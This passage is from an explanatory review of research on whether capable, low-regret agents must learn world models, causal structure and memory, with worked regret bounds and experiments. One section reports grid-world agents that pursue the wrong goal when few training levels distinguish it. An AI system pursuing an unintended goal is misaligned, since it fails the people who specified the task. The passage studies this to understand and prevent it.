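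The short horizon is only one reason for this. The bets in the previous section also took one step, but they revealed probabilities because the shifts could vary the odds by any amount. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reveals probabilities without shifts by offering the agent a choice between a bet on an event and a lottery with a stated chance of winning. If an optimal agent prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but not to an 80% lottery, the event's probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. Without lotteries that have different chances of winning, we might learn only that the event is more likely than not.

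### When only the average regret is low

The results so far assume a bound on the agent's regret for every goal used in the proof. Nayebi requires only low average regret across those goals, with equal weight on every combination of state, action and next state and on every value of k. The agent may randomize, but the observer must know the probability of each choice. The conditions on the environment are the same as before, and at least one choice of action must make a difference.

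The proof treats each goal as a bet between two options whose chances of being right add up to one. Call the better option's chance minus 1/2 the margin. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its regret is at least

w · 4 · margin / (1 + 2 · margin)

For example, if the better option is right 75% of the time, the margin is 0.25 and the regret is at least 0.667w. A bound on regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear bets, but it barely limits errors on nearly even bets, because those errors add almost no regret.

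To separate the two kinds of bet, the proof picks a cutoff γ between 0 and 1/2. Ignoring a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first term comes from the nearly even bets, which become a smaller share of the total as n grows. The second comes from mistakes on clear bets. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, t is 1.73 and c is 0.667.

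| Attempts, n | t/√n | 0.05/c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

The constant term means that longer goals can't make up for mistakes that the agent keeps making. Suppose an agent chooses optimally for 95% of the combinations. The other 5% are impossible transitions, but the agent always bets that they will occur. Its regret on those bets is 1, so its average regret is 0.05. We would estimate a probability of about 1 for each of them, which gives an average error of about 0.05 no matter how large n is. Moving γ closer to 1/2 lowers the constant term toward 0.05 but makes the first term larger. This example shows that no proof could bring the bound below 0.05.

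Richens, Abel and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and five actions, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because most of it was in what the agents had learned.

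Every agent failed completely on some goals, so a theorem about worst-case regret would have guaranteed nothing. The results are good evidence that low average regret can be enough to recover a model. But these agents were programmed to build an explicit model and plan with it, so the results are not evidence that training forces agents to learn one.

### Which causal relations the tests recover

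These tests recover the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action. Nayebi points out that this is causal knowledge if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. That condition fails if, for example, a hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome.

The tests do not generally recover causal relations among parts of the state that change at the same time. For example, the environment might draw new values for both X and Y, the two variables from the previous section, at every step.

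| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 0 | 30% | 20% |

These percentages determine the best policy for every goal, however long, in this environment. As before, they fit both causal directions, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which direction is true. But once a shift fixes X, the odds of Y differ under the two models. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

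The agent's own actions can sometimes fill this gap. If one action set X to 0 and changed nothing else, the probabilities recovered from the tests would include its effect on Y.

Counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, also remain undetermined. Imagine a lamp controlled by a hidden coin toss. In one version, the lamp lights on heads, whatever the agent does. In the other, it lights on heads if the agent leaves a switch alone and on tails if the agent flips it. In both versions, the lamp lights half the time whether or not the agent flips the switch. Suppose the agent leaves the switch alone and the lamp lights. If the agent had flipped the switch, the lamp would still have lit in the first version, but not in the second. Nayebi uses an equivalent pair of models to show that even knowing exactly what every action does isn't enough to answer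 such questions.

### When nobody tells the agent where it is

An agent that isn't told which environment it is in has to infer this from experience. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that this constrains its memory. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through that state. If an agent is close enough to optimal in both environments, its memory on reaching the state must tend to differ between them. Otherwise it would act the same way in that state in both environments.

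They illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a fork, where the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower branch. In one environment the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Always committing to one branch would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded in only 19% of trials because it often failed to commit to either. Three networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of trials, and a network without memory that was given the environment as input always succeeded.

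Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the environment from the networks' internal states. On the agent's first visit to the fork, they could do no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. On later visits, after the agent had tried a branch, they were right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory. The theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment. It requires an agent that is nearly optimal in both environments from the start, which is impossible here because the agent first reaches the fork without knowing how the controls work.

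An agent needs only one bit of memory to tell two environments apart, far less than it needs to model either. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's memory encodes the local effects of its actions if one can also use that memory to predict how well the agent would do at extra goals designed to probe those effects. The experiment would not prepare an agent for a third environment, such as one that swaps left and right.

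Nayebi proves a related result for average regret. If an agent's memory does not distinguish two histories that require opposite bets, the agent must do badly on at least one of them. For instance, if this happens in 10% of tests and the margins are at least 0.25, the average regret is at least 0.033.

The choice of tests matters too. Cifuentes shows that the earlier results about button-press goals hold even for an agent that can't see. After its first choice, such an agent can act at random until it has made enough attempts. Only the first choice is hard, and it depends on a single probability. Success at these goals therefore reveals that probability, but doesn't show that the agent can find its way around. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, and that it does not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

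### One large failure in a good average

If an agent has an average regret of δ over N equally weighted shifts, its regret on one of them can be as high as Nδ, up to the maximum the task allows. With an average of 0.01 over 50 shifts, the regret on one shift could be 0.5. For the average alone to guarantee a regret of at most 0.05 on each of 1,000 shifts, it would have to be 0.00005 or less.

An agent's one failure may be on the only test that reveals a causal relation. In the previous section, an optimal agent bet on Y = 1 when X was fixed at 1, and on Y = 0 when X was fixed at 0. An agent that always bets on Y = 1 has no regret in the first case and 0.10 in the second. If the second case is one of 50 shifts and the agent bets optimally on the other 49, its average regret is only 0.002, even though it ignores X.

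Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar problem in their grid worlds. In two of three tasks, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, about 1% was enough. Their most advanced regret-based method, which also made small changes to the levels, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it required the best possible score for each level. A version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task.

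When none of the original levels distinguished the two goals, the regret-based methods generally had no distinguishing levels to prioritize. The exception was a version that could create such levels through random changes.

### Distinctions that no test probes

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a simple example of how a missing test can hurt a learner. The learner watches demonstrations in which the demonstrator always takes the same action and earns 1/2. A second action, which nobody tries, earns 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another. If the learner takes the untried action with probability r, its regret is (1 − r)/2 in the first environment and r/2 in the second, so it is at least 1/4 in one of them. More demonstrations would not help because they never include the second action, whereas trying that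 action once would show which environment the learner is in.

Similarly, testing more goals in one environment can't replace a test that fixes X. Nayebi accepts this limit and writes that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

### Why broad competence might still help

Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that an agent should be competent at many goals it has never practiced. To do well at a variety of tasks, it must learn a model of its environment, and an accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any other goal there. A fairly small set of simple goals already determines the model, so training would not have to include most of the goals the agent might later face. The researchers suggest this could explain why large AI models develop abilities that nobody trained them to have.

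This is a good reason to expect success at untested goals in a familiar environment, as long as the agent can use the information its choices contain, which an agent with only a list of switching points might not be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to expect success in new environments, because several causal graphs can fit the same probabilities.

Nayebi gives another reason. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must make the same distinctions. Nayebi connects this with evidence that networks trained on more general tasks come to represent information in increasingly similar ways, which also resemble activity in animal brains. Broadly competent agents may therefore converge on the same picture of the world, but they could also share a mistake that none of the tests would expose.

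As for rare failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or constructing the situations where an agent does worst. If so, the gap between average and worst-case regret could narrow. The same ability could help with untested distinctions, but only if the system can create new kinds of situations and the reward in them is correct. To find out whether X causes Y, it would need a simulator or a real experiment that sets X independently of Y.
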